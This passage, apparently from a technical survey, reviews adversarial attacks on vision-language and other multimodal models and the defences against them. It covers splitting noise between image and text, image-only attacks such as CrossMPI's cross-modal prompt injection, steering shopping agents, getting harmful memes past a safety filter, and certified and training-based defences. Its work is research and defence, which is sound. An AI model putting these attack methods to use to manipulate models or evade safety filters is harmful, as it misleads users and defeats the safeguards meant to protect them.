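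The attack isn't guaranteed to preserve meaning either. Although a patch over the background is harmless, one over the only detail that determines the label may leave people unable to label the post too. SparseMA searches for the image patches the model relies on most, and people may rely on the same ones. Yu and colleagues didn't ask people to label the altered posts. They measured similarity with an automatic joint score, which barely changed even when the patches were large.

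Some of the word changes are also conspicuous. In one example, "Back to school stress" becomes "Back aux school stress", and in another, "How does this happen?" becomes "How does ec happen?" Each change replaces one word with another from a list of supposed synonyms, and would stand out more than many kinds of pixel noise.

What happens to an image after the attack can also affect the best split. Yu and colleagues randomly changed the brightness of the altered images to between half and one and a half times the original:

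| Attack on CLIP, MVSA-Multi | Original brightness | Random brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS (image only) | 70.7% | 28.0% |
| Sparse-RS with PWWS (image and text) | 71.8% | 36.5% |
| SparseMA | 82.5% | 38.9% |

Adding word changes to Sparse-RS raised its success rate by 1.1 points at the original brightness but by 8.5 points after the brightness changed. Brightness doesn't affect words, so an attack that chooses its split by querying the model with a pristine image may rely too much on the image if a camera or website alters it later.

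### Adjusting the split by the model's confidence

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *AMA*, built on VLATTACK with an attack that adjusts how strongly it changes each modality. AMA, short for Adaptive Multimodal Attack, tries the image and the text separately first. If both fail, it measures the difficulty $D$ of the input as 1 minus the model's confidence in its answer, and sets the two strengths to

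$$\varepsilon_I = \varepsilon_0(1 + \gamma D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon_T = \varepsilon_0(1 - \gamma D)$$

with $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. The two strengths always add up to 0.2, so this is a summed budget. If the model is 90% confident, the image gets 0.103 and the text 0.097. If it is 20% confident, they get 0.124 and 0.076. The image's share can never fall below half or rise above 65%.

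The reasoning is that a hard input needs more disruption, and that adding noise is safer than changing the words more, which might alter the meaning. But the rule doesn't measure which modality is more vulnerable, so it would still favour the image in a case like BLIP visual reasoning, where the text attack was stronger. Low confidence is also an odd reason to strengthen the attack, because a low-confidence answer is often easy to change.

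It is unclear how a text strength $\varepsilon_T$ of 0.076 affects a sentence. In the text step that Shi and colleagues describe, the attack takes candidates from BERT-Attack, discards those below a fixed similarity threshold and keeps the one that raises the loss most. No part of this step, as described, scales with $\varepsilon_T$. If $\varepsilon_T$ has no effect, the rule adds noise to the image without reducing the perturbation of the text.

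In question answering, AMA succeeded on 89.56% of inputs against ViLT and 61.82% against BLIP, compared with 78.05% and 48.7% for VLATTACK. This is weak evidence for an adaptive split because the image budgets probably differed. Shi and colleagues state a budget of 0.2 for all the attacks, which is 51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But their figures for VLATTACK and Co-Attack on ViLT question answering are identical to those Yin and colleagues obtained at 16/255, which suggests that Shi and colleagues copied the figures instead of rerunning the attacks with the larger budget.

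They also tested AMA's parts on 1,000 inputs and found that adjusting for difficulty raised the success rate. That comparison avoids the problem of copied figures, but the adjustment can only increase the image strength, by up to 30%. A fair test would compare it with a fixed split with the same average amount of noise.

### Adaptive splits in 2025 and 2026

Adaptive splits still seem rare in attacks on images and text. Zhang and colleagues reallocated a budget in their work on VARMAT, but they changed features inside the model. Shen and colleagues' joint attack, published in November 2026, still fixes a pixel cap and a word cap in advance.

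One reason may be that choosing a split for each input requires feedback from the target. *HQA-VLAttack*, from April 2026, describes VLATTACK as one of the most advanced query-based attacks but criticizes the large number of queries it needs. Its own method uses transfer, so it cannot check whether the altered image alone would have fooled the target. It changes one word in every text and alters every image. An attacker could stop as soon as the input fools the surrogate, but the change might be too weak to fool a different model.

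When replacing a word, HQA-VLAttack prefers synonyms from word embeddings that keep antonyms apart, and picks the one that makes the text match the image least. It adapts the content of each change to the input but keeps the size limits fixed.

Research on images alone shows that allocating noise better can make an attack more effective. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) moves noise within an image towards the regions that matter most to the model's output, while keeping the average change per colour value no larger than before. A setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the attack concentrates the noise.

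| $\lambda$ | Share of noise in the most important 10% of the image (ImageNet) | Success rate (ImageNet) | Success rate (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.49% | 24.0% | 10.2% |
| 0.35 | 21.18% | 40.8% | 20.6% |
| 0.75 | 24.49% | 43.0% | 16.9% |
| 1.0 | 25.71% | 41.0% | 14.7% |

Concentrating the noise nearly doubled the success rate on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and doubled it on the small images of CIFAR-10. But the most concentrated setting was never the best. Under a purely linear model, the best attack would put as much noise as the limits allow in the most important places, so these results suggest diminishing returns.

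The choice of norm matters here, as it does when dividing the budget between modalities. The successful redistribution did not increase the average change, but it consistently increased the largest change to a single colour value. It would therefore count as using a larger budget under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which most joint attacks use.

*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) uses the same unit for two modalities in an attack on a self-driving policy. The policy receives camera images and numerical data such as the vehicle's motion and planned route. The attack replaces one of these two inputs with a real reading from a few moments earlier, without adding noise, so the camera and the vehicle data no longer describe the same instant.

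At each time step, a learned attacker receives the current inputs, the action the policy would normally take and the remaining budget. It decides whether to attack and, if so, whether to delay the camera or the vehicle data. Every attack uses one unit of the budget, whichever input it targets, and the attacker gets a reward only if a collision follows. The part that chooses the input is trained only on the steps where an attack takes place.

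In a driving simulator, this method produced more than twice the collision rate of the strongest earlier attack against one type of policy, with 17.8% fewer attacks. Xiong and Chang optimised the timing and the choice of input together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right modality.

The same delay applies to both inputs, so an attack on the camera and an attack on the vehicle data count equally against the attacker's budget, but they may not be equally easy to detect. A slightly outdated camera image may look normal in slow traffic, while an old speed reading could conflict with other instruments during hard braking.

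## When the image carries the whole change

An attacker who posts a photograph that other people will ask a model about controls only the photograph. The text budget is then zero, even if the model is more vulnerable to changes in the text. This restriction can make the attack much less successful. When ALBEF had to find the image for a caption, the universal attack HRA succeeded 58% of the time with one changed word and 21% with image noise.

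### Who supplies which input

| Situation | The attacker supplies | Others supply | Text budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ask a model about a posted photo | The photo | The question | Zero |
| A model reads a web page with several pictures | Some of the pictures | The other pictures and the text | Zero |
| A shopping assistant compares products | One product's photo and description | The shopper's request and rival listings | Open for the description only |
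| A model reviews a research paper | The paper's text and figures | The review instructions | Open for the paper only |
| Someone posts a photo with a question to a chatbot | The photo and the question | Nothing | Undefined, as there is no original question |

Studies of online shops usually let the attacker change both the image and the text. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025), the seller may add a limited amount of noise to the product photo and reword the description, as long as the new wording is grammatical, similar in meaning and free of false information. *C3H* (2026) requires the edited text and image to each look natural and to fit each other.

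*VENOMREC* (2026) measures how well the altered image and text fit together by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A steady score suggests that a filter comparing the two would not detect the attack. The score is a weaker guide to what people notice, because a clumsy description can still match its picture. Pixel noise can also move an image's embedding without changing what a shopper sees, so the score could stay high even when a listing's words and picture plainly disagree.

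Researchers sometimes hold fixed an input that a real attacker could change. The merchant in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) controls a product's image but not the platform's code or competitors' images. Most merchants also write their own product descriptions, so an image-only test may understate what they could do.

An attacker may also control only part of the text. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), the attacker wrote the paper under automated review and can alter its text and figures, but not the reviewer's instructions.

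The last row of the table comes from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), which imagines an attacker who can make a model perceive any picture while people see a different one. Even this attacker couldn't make a well-informed model announce a false death in reply to "who died today?" But if people see a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death, the model perceives a photograph of a living billionaire, and the attacker asks "who is it?", the model's honest answer starts a false rumour.

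The attacker in this example wrote the question from scratch, so there is no original question to use for counting changed words or measuring similarity. The question only has to look like something a person might ask.

### Preparing for a question someone else will type

An attacker who can't change the question can still alter the image with expected questions in mind. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this to protect privacy, altering photographs so that a model would answer "unknown" to questions about private details, such as a person's age, but still answer ordinary questions.

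Bai and colleagues protect a photograph by adding noise capped at 16/255. While computing the noise, they also shift the embeddings of the private questions in the direction that makes the protection fail, so the noise has to work against a harder version of each question. They take one such text step for every five image steps and discard the text changes at the end, so only the photograph changes in the final product.

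They used a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the ordinary ones to compute the noise, then tested it on all of them. The model answered "unknown" to 93.0% of the private questions and gave nearly unchanged answers to 92.4% of the ordinary ones. The protection depended heavily on the model. On LLaVA-1.5, which they hadn't used to compute the noise, only 10.4% of the answers to private questions changed.

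### How much noise an image-only attack needs

Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on public CLIP models and tested the images on commercial and open models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick. In one test, they started with photographs of ten public figures and made nine altered versions of each, one meant to resemble each of the other nine people to the model. They then asked four models to name the person in each of the 90 images.

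With the image perturbation capped at 8/255, the models named the intended wrong person in 22.2% to 54.4% of cases. They failed to name the right person in 84.4% to 95.6%, so hiding an identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. All four models almost never named the intended person at 4/255, and they did so much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255.

The noise cap an attacker needs also depends on the picture and the goal. In a comparison of two smartwatches, noise at 4/255 on the image of the better one was enough to make most of six models recommend the other. Photographs of medicine boxes needed 32/255, presumably because the models could read the printed words. An attacker who can also edit the text might be able to change a word instead of adding so much noise, but one limited to the image has to add more noise or use a different picture.

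At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues found the noise barely noticeable in some images and more apparent in others. They acknowledge that attentive users could detect some of the attacks, but they didn't test this on viewers. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, people flagged 42% of altered images at 16/255, half the cap used for the medicine boxes.

The model's answer can also reveal the attack. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of worn, unbranded shoes, Grok recommended them and praised their "Air Jordan styling". A user who had noticed nothing odd in the photograph could still wonder where the brand came from. Neither an image budget nor a text budget limits what the answer reveals.

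### Moving the cap around within one image

An attacker who can't change the text can still choose where in the image to put the noise. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called CrossMPI that does this. The attacker knows the user's question in advance but can't edit it. The altered image makes the model answer a different question that the attacker chose.

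CrossMPI gives each pixel its own cap. A pixel gets a larger weight $w_{ij}$ if it matters to the meaning of the picture, and a smaller one if it is both unimportant and far from the main subject. With $\varepsilon$ for the base cap and $\bar{w}$ for the average weight, the pixel's cap is

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \varepsilon\left(1 - \lambda + \lambda\,\frac{w_{ij}}{\bar{w}}\right)$$

The average cap stays at $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the caps vary across pixels. Yang and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 16/255$ and $\lambda = 0.3$. A pixel with twice the average weight then gets a cap of 20.8/255, and a pixel with zero weight gets 11.2/255. Under the usual $\ell_\infty$ norm, this budget is larger than a uniform 16/255.

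The benefit was small. The table averages the success rates on four models that Yang and colleagues hadn't used to compute the noise. The averages aren't in their paper.

| How the caps vary | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Same cap everywhere | 90.0% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 88.8% |
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | 89.3% |
| $\lambda = 0.3$ | 92.0% |
| $\lambda = 0.4$ | 88.2% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 88.0% |

Only one of these five settings beat a uniform cap, by two points. Yang and colleagues chose that setting after seeing these results, so some of its lead may be luck. The sample also seems to have been smaller than the 500 images per dataset they describe drawing. With 500 images, every success rate would be a multiple of 0.2%, but many of the rates, such as 96.08% and 83.33%, fit a sample of 102. With 102 images, two points is about two images per model.

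The overall cap made more difference. Success generally rose as Yang and colleagues raised the cap from 8/255 to 24/255, although at 8/255 it was already above 70% on every model in that test. Across their main experiments, on six models and three datasets, CrossMPI succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, ranging from 12.75% to 96.08%.

The stealth measurements comparing CrossMPI with other attacks show a problem with scoring images by similarity alone. One of those other attacks prints an instruction on the picture, where anyone can read it.

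| Attack | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| CrossMPI | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| Three other noise attacks | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.86 |
| Printed instruction | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

The printed instruction has by far the best scores because it leaves most of the picture unchanged. Yang and colleagues point out that users can see it directly. People easily notice words because of their meaning, even when the words cover few pixels, and neither metric measures this.

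### Spreading the noise over several images

*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on models that read several pictures at once. The attacker's pictures appear among other people's, for example as adverts on a web page. The attacker can't edit the text or the other pictures, and doesn't know how many pictures the model will read.

LAMP learns a small set of noise patterns, each capped at 12/255, that work on many images. Part of its training objective increases attention to the altered images while the model processes the clean ones. Noise in two images can therefore disturb how the model uses the rest.

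LAMP succeeded 75.8% of the time on average across seven models and five sets of questions, compared with 56.3% for the strongest earlier attacks. Ishmam and colleagues count any incorrect output as a success, so both figures may include questions the models would have got wrong without an attack.

Success rose sharply when the researchers altered two pictures instead of one, but altering more than two made little further difference. Two altered pictures beat one at every noise cap they tried, and they infer that an attacker could use two pictures to keep success high with fainter noise. At the same cap, though, two pictures carry twice as much noise in total.

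Signal detection theory suggests that spreading noise across pictures can make it harder to detect. In Zhao and colleagues' study, $d'$ was 0.88 at 8/255 and 1.85 at 16/255. If each picture gives the viewer an independent clue, two pictures at 8/255 have a joint $d'$ of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.88 \approx 1.24$, so they would be harder to detect than a single picture at 16/255, even though the viewer has two chances to notice something.

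Ishmam and colleagues report an LPIPS distance of 0.021 for LAMP and 0.068 for the best earlier attack. LAMP's distance is also much lower than CrossMPI's, but the two studies used different caps and pictures, and LPIPS can also vary with the network that computes it. Ishmam and colleagues cite an appendix for details of the measurement, but that appendix is about transfer between models. They didn't test the images on human viewers, so the low distance is encouraging for the attacker but doesn't establish that people would miss the noise.

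### MMAS and its limit on text

All the attacks from *Answer It or Not?* to LAMP leave the user's prompt unchanged, so the only input change they need to show is hard to notice is the one to the image. MMAS, the attack in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, changes the prompt too. It computes one noise pattern for all images together with one learned change for all prompts, to push models towards a chosen reply, such as "I am sorry".

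MMAS limits the text change only by distance in embedding space. It changes the original prompt's embedding $e$ to $e + \delta_T$, with $\|\delta_T\|_2 \le 0.5$. How strict this limit is depends on the length of $e$, which the paper doesn't give. If $e$ has length 1, the cosine similarity between the two embeddings can fall to 0.87. If it has length 10, the similarity can't fall below 0.998.

The paper shows no altered prompts and describes no step for turning the new embedding back into words. It also doesn't measure the prompts' grammar, fluency or preserved meaning. Its similarity scores compare the model's replies with the target reply, so a high score shows that the attack is strong but not whether it is stealthy.

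Even the image limit is unclear. One passage gives the cap as 8/255 and another as 16/255.

The paper is also unclear about whether the final attack changes the text at all. According to one sentence, the text perturbation applies "only during training", yet the final attack also uses it across prompts. If it applied only during training, MMAS would resemble the method of Bai and colleagues, and the text perturbation would not need to be hard to notice. That reading would also explain how the researchers could test MMAS on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, which accept typed words but not altered embeddings. They report success rates of 38% to 50% on these services.

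The ablation supports the opposite conclusion, because it includes a text-only attack, which must change the text when the model answers. The table shows how similar LLaVA's replies were to the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The first row comes from the paper's main results for the same model and dataset.

| Attack | All tasks | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.424 | 0.472 |
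| Image only | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Text only | 0.681 | 0.543 |
| Both, without joint optimisation | 0.793 | 0.710 |
| Both (MMAS) | 0.872 | 0.854 |

Across all tasks, the text change contributed about as much as the image change. On general questions, replies were slightly further from the target with image noise alone than with no attack, so the high joint score depended on the text change. Much of MMAS's strength therefore comes from the text change, and nobody has measured how visible that change is.

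Joint optimisation raised the overall score from 0.793 to 0.872. The paper attributes the gain to a term meant to align the image and text gradients. But the printed term is the squared product of the two gradients, and the attack minimises it, which would push the gradients towards right angles to each other. The formula may contain a sign error, or the gain may have another cause.

### When only the image has a strict limit

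A joint attack is at least as noticeable as its most noticeable part, if the observer uses both inputs well. Suppose the image noise has a $d'$ of 0.22, roughly what Zhao and colleagues' results imply for 2/255, and the text has a $d'$ of 1.05, the average for the reviews that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested. The joint $d'$ is 1.07. Removing the noise would lower it only to 1.05, so reducing the noise would hardly make the attack stealthier.

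A strict image limit doesn't show that a joint attack is stealthy if the text limit is loose or doesn't correspond to anything a reader would notice. The same objection applies to *Band Together*, which caps its embedding changes "for imperceptibility", although shoppers never see embeddings.

Even with a loose text limit, people might not notice the change, because a learned prompt could still read naturally. To find out, researchers would have to print the altered prompts and ask people to read them. Shen and colleagues describe only the image changes in their joint attack as imperceptible. They show the replaced words beside the originals and acknowledge that the text changes are more noticeable.

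## Defending when the attacker chooses the split

Testing a model against image noise at 2/255 and one changed word measures its robustness to that combination. An attacker can use a different one, such as noise at 8/255 with the original text, or a clean image with two changed words. A defence that does well at the tested budgets can fail at these others.

### A grid of budgets

The figures in this table are invented. Model A trained on heavy image noise with ordinary text, and model B trained on milder changes to both. Each cell gives A's accuracy, then B's, under the strongest attack within the image and text budgets.

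| Image budget | No words changed | One word | Two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 78% | 52%, 68% | 35%, 60% |
| 2/255 | 76%, 72% | 47%, 62% | 30%, 54% |
| 4/255 | 71%, 63% | 42%, 53% | 25%, 45% |
| 8/255 | 62%, 44% | 33%, 35% | 18%, 28% |

Testing only 8/255 with unchanged text would put A ahead by 18 points, while testing only 2/255 with one changed word would put B ahead by 15. If people notice these two combinations equally often, a stealthy attacker can use either. The attacker would choose the changed word against A, leaving 47% accuracy, and the larger image perturbation against B, leaving 44%. Against this attacker, the models are about equally robust, which neither test alone would show.

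Readers with a full grid can repeat this calculation with their own estimate of what people notice. The grid should include the row and column where one budget is zero, since many attackers control only one input. Each cell needs a separate attack run at its own pair of budgets. If the reported accuracy rises as a budget grows, the search at the larger budget was too weak.

### Protecting each modality separately

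Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured two edges of such a grid in *Robustness in Both Domains*. They separately trained CLIP's image encoder to resist noise and its text encoder to resist typing errors, then tested the four possible pairings of original and retrained encoders. The image task was to classify photographs with noise at 2/255, and the text task was to sort news stories with one changed character.

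| Robust encoder | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attacked | News, no attack | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Making the image encoder robust did not protect against attacks on the text, or vice versa. Results on attacked images alone would not have shown this.

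Robustness to image-only and text-only attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to joint attacks. The model in the earlier example has a lead of 3 and vulnerability indicators of 3 for the image and 1 for the text, so an image change below 1 is safe by itself, and so is a text change below 3. But an image change of 0.9 and a text change of 2.9 could together reduce the lead by as much as 5.6. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that joint attacks might still succeed against their encoders, and they didn't test any.

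Other researchers have tried joint attacks on defended models. *SoK* (2024) combined JPEG compression, which removes some pixel noise, with the grammar checker LanguageTool. This combination was the best defence it tried against Co-Attack, but the model still found the right caption only about half the time. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) trained CLIP on image and text attacks together. That model resisted Co-Attack better than one trained on image attacks alone, in classification and in retrieval with noise at 2/255.

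### MMCert: a guarantee for counted changes

Empirical tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to run. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated budgets can change the model's answer. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced what it describes as the first certified defence for multimodal models.

MMCert treats each modality as a collection of elements, such as pixels or video frames. It runs the model many times, each time on a few randomly chosen elements from each modality, and returns the most common prediction.

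Suppose modality $i$ has $n_i$ elements, MMCert keeps $k_i$ of them each time, and the attacker may modify up to $r_i$. The chance that a random selection contains no modified element is

$$q = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

A selection without modified elements looks exactly as it did before the attack, so the attacker can influence at most a share $1 - q$ of the votes. At worst, all of those move from the winning answer to the runner-up. If $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, then, apart from tiny rounding terms, the answer can't change as long as

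$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1 - q)$$

The same proof, with small adjustments, covers attackers who add or delete elements.

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on two tasks, neither of which involved text. One was recognising emotions in short clips of actors speaking, using video and sound. The other was finding the road in driving scenes, using a colour image and a depth image.

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right and for which the proof holds. On the emotion task, it was over 40% when the attacker could modify up to eight video frames and eight audio frames. An older method that pools all the elements and samples from the pool certified 0%.

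The same number of frames covers much less time in audio than in video. Each 3.6-second clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, so eight video frames last about a quarter of a second and eight audio frames last less than half a millisecond. Modifying a video frame also weakens the guarantee almost four times as much as modifying an audio frame, because MMCert selects each video frame more often. It kept 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames each time, so a given video frame appeared in 4.6% of selections and a given audio frame in 1.3%.

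The defender sets this exchange rate by choosing how much of each modality to keep. On the road scenes, Wang and colleagues found it best to keep fewer elements from whichever modality the attacker could change more. This helps a defender who knows the attacker's split, but an attacker who sees the defender's settings can choose the split afterwards.

At ten modified frames in each modality, certified accuracy fell to zero, but no model could have passed with the 100 votes that MMCert took per clip. The formula requires a lead of about 0.93 at that point, and at the study's confidence level even 100 unanimous votes establish only that $p_A$ is at least 0.915. The zero therefore doesn't show that any attack succeeded. The same arithmetic suggests that the pooled method couldn't have certified anything at eight frames, so some of MMCert's advantage there may come from the small number of votes.

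### From frames to pixels and words

MMCert could cover an attack that changes a few pixels or patches, but not ordinary image noise. Noise at 2/255 changes nearly every pixel, so every selection contains modified elements. That makes $q$ zero and the required lead 2, which is impossible.

Short texts are also a problem. For example, suppose an attacker may change one word of the six-word question "What is the table made of?" If MMCert keeps three words, half of the selections include the changed one, and the required lead is 1, which means complete certainty. If it keeps two, the required lead falls to 0.67, but the model has to answer from fragments such as "is made" or "the table". Any change to the image raises the required lead further.

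A guarantee for pixels and words therefore needs a different kind of randomness, one that leaves most of the picture and the sentence readable. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, developed one. Randomized smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and looks at the share that get a particular label. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, which limits how far that share can move. For an image alone, if the share is $p_A$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no change with a 2-norm of $\varepsilon$ or less can push it below

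$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Delattre and colleagues add random noise to the image and replace random tokens in the text. In their proof, they rank the noisy copies by how much more likely each one is after the attack than before. For a joint attack, this ratio is the image's ratio multiplied by the text's. In the worst case, the copies with the highest products get the wrong label. Separate image and text certificates would each rank the copies by only one ratio and miss those with moderately high values of both, so their guarantees can't simply be added together.

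The test used a safety filter and 400 memes that the filter classifies as harmful only when it receives the image and text together. To get a meme past the filter, the attacker may add noise to the image and append up to $d$ tokens to the text.

| Method | Average certified image radius (2-norm) | Average certified number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
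| Joint | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

A joint guarantee was therefore only slightly weaker than the separate ones. But these averages cover only the 100 memes for which at least one method could prove any guarantee.

Delattre and colleagues also report certified accuracy over a range of image and text budgets, which comes closest to the grid described above. With three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at the lower of two noise settings. With five or more tokens, almost no inputs could be certified, even with hardly any change to the image. A radius of 0.5 is also small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 2/255 gives a 2-norm of about 3.

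Word replacements were harder to certify against than additions. The joint method could guarantee its verdict against an average of only 0.33 replaced tokens, compared with 1.02 for the text-only method. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make a harmful prompt harmless. This is again the problem of validity, because a defence should not guarantee the same verdict on a text whose meaning has changed.

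The guarantee applies only to "unsafe" verdicts, which the filter gives if more than about 5 in 100,000 noisy copies look unsafe. Such a low threshold makes the verdict hard to overturn but also makes false alarms on harmless memes more likely.

The method is also slow, taking about 500 seconds per input on a high-end processor, compared with 156 for the image-only version. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that smoothing can work with a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples at little loss, but Delattre and colleagues describe that approach as effectively treating the model as a vision model.

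Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert-style sub-sampling on the same memes. It certified none of them, no matter how much of each input they kept. A meme that is harmful only through the combination of picture and caption probably stops looking harmful once most of either is missing.

### Enlarging the weaker margin

Training can also reduce an attacker's advantage from choosing the split, by making the modalities more equal. Yang and colleagues turned their formula for the guaranteed minimum distance into a training method called certifiable robust multi-modal training, or CRMT. It has two steps:

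1. Train the model with an extra term that enlarges whichever modality's margin is smaller, so the model can't neglect one input.
2. Freeze the encoders and adjust how much each modality counts in the decision, in the direction that increases the guaranteed distance.

In an ordinary classifier, the same weights affect both the margins and the balance between modalities, so improving one can damage the other. Yang and colleagues separate the two by giving each modality a classifier with perpendicular, unit-length weight vectors and using a separate set of weights to balance the modalities.

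The table shows accuracy when PGD attacks both modalities at once. VGGSound and Kinetics-Sounds combine video with sound, while UCF101 combines video frames with optical flow, which records motion between frames.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.8% | 43.1% | 5.6% |
| CRMT | 46.8% | 43.3% | 12.4% |
| Adversarial | 50.7% | 59.8% | 40.9% |
| Adversarial with CRMT | 60.2% | 60.2% | 41.4% |

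CRMT added 20 points to ordinary training on Kinetics-Sounds and almost nothing on UCF101. On all three datasets, adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs, helped more by itself than CRMT did. Adding CRMT to adversarial training gave a large improvement only on Kinetics-Sounds.

CRMT also reduced the imbalance on Kinetics-Sounds without removing it. With ordinary training, accuracy was 50.6 points lower when PGD attacked the sound than when it attacked the pictures. CRMT narrowed this gap to 35.5 points. With adversarial training, the gap was 26.3 points without CRMT and 23.4 with it. Even with CRMT, an attacker who could change only one modality would lower accuracy more by changing the sound.

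### Penalising steep gradients

VARMAT, by Zhang and colleagues, reduces vulnerability more directly. During adversarial training, it adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient for each modality:

$$\beta \sum_m \left\|\nabla_{x_m} L\right\|$$

A vulnerable modality has a steep gradient and contributes more to the penalty, so training automatically concentrates on it. The weight $\beta$ was 1,000 on one dataset and 50 on the other two.

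Zhang and colleagues report improvements in accuracy under attack of up to 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 percentage points on three datasets. Each is the best case from several attacks and four versions of fast adversarial training:

| Dataset | Inputs | Without VARMAT | With VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) | Video, text, audio | 55.76% | 68.49% |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | Video, text, audio | 35.82% | 58.03% |
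| AVMNIST (digits) | Image, audio | 1.55% | 12.74% |

Despite the gain on the digits, the defended model was still wrong most of the time under attack, and the defense lowered accuracy without an attack from 67.72% to 62.16%. The median gain across the twelve trained models was smaller, at about 6.5 points against the strongest version of the attack that moves its budget to the vulnerable modality.

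An alternative is to train on that reallocated attack, in which the attacker chooses the split, but this made the model less robust on the sentiment data. The table shows accuracy under ordinary PGD with equal shares for each modality, with a column for each of the four versions of fast adversarial training.

| What training does | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks all modalities equally | 55.76% | 63.77% | 63.79% | 61.73% |
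| Uses reallocated attacks | 35.54% | 17.51% | 52.14% | 26.60% |
| Attacks only the most vulnerable modality | 51.88% | 59.96% | 62.76% | 64.98% |
| Penalises only the most vulnerable modality | 62.63% | 66.79% | 65.15% | 63.45% |
| Uses VARMAT | 68.49% | 68.58% | 67.46% | 65.58% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that fast training methods reuse perturbations from earlier rounds, which causes problems if each modality's budget keeps changing. That can't be the full explanation, because FGSM-RS still lost 20 points even though, by their own description, it doesn't reuse perturbations. Training may also have made the models better at resisting concentrated attacks but worse at resisting evenly spread ones. The ablation tested only equal shares, so it doesn't show how well these models resist the kind of attack they trained on.

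All of these attacks changed features inside the model. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the raw inputs instead, the four VARMAT models scored 9.58%, 50.03%, 39.33% and 53.67%. The FGSM-RS model scored lowest, although it had gained 12.73 points under the feature attack. The raw-input attack may have produced unrealistic input values, so these scores could understate the models' robustness.

### Coordinated training for recommender systems

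*Band Together* is the only training study here that focuses on images and text, though it too alters embeddings instead of pictures and descriptions. Its method, UAT-MC, has to protect a shop's recommender system without knowing which product a dishonest seller will promote, so it treats every product as a possible target. In each training step, it perturbs the image and text embeddings of a product the user chose and one they didn't to make the system rank the pair wrongly. It also uses the gradient-alignment term from the study's attacks.

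The study varied the strength of both the training and the attack. The table shows the percentage by which an attack increased a product's appearances in users' top 50, for one system on sports products. Budgets are percentages of the size of the embeddings.

| Training budget | Attack at 2.5% | Attack at 5% | Attack at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 735% | 4,637% | 25,723% |
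| 2.5% | 277% | 1,946% | 14,000% |
| 5% | 59% | 293% | 2,357% |
| 7.5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Testing only against the weakest attack might make a system trained at 5% seem adequate. At 10%, the attack made the product appear about 25 times as often as before. Results also vary by product type. On baby products, the strongest attack still caused an increase of 144% even after training at 10%.

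This grid always raises the image and text budgets together. It therefore shows the effect of a stronger attacker, but not of one who puts the whole budget into the image or the whole budget into the text.

Coordination helped in one of the two systems tested but made little difference in the other. In the first system, the strongest attack raised a clothing product's share of users from 0.036% to 1.438% when there was no defense. Under the same attack, the share reached 0.312% after training without coordination and 0.038% after training with it. *Band Together* attributes the benefit to stronger attacks during training, but aligning the gradients barely strengthened the attacks in its own tests, so the improvement may have another cause.

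Protection also made ordinary recommendations worse. On sports products, the first system's recall, which measures how often it recommends something the user wanted, fell by about 13% in relative terms. Adversarial training caused nearly all of that drop, and coordination added very little.
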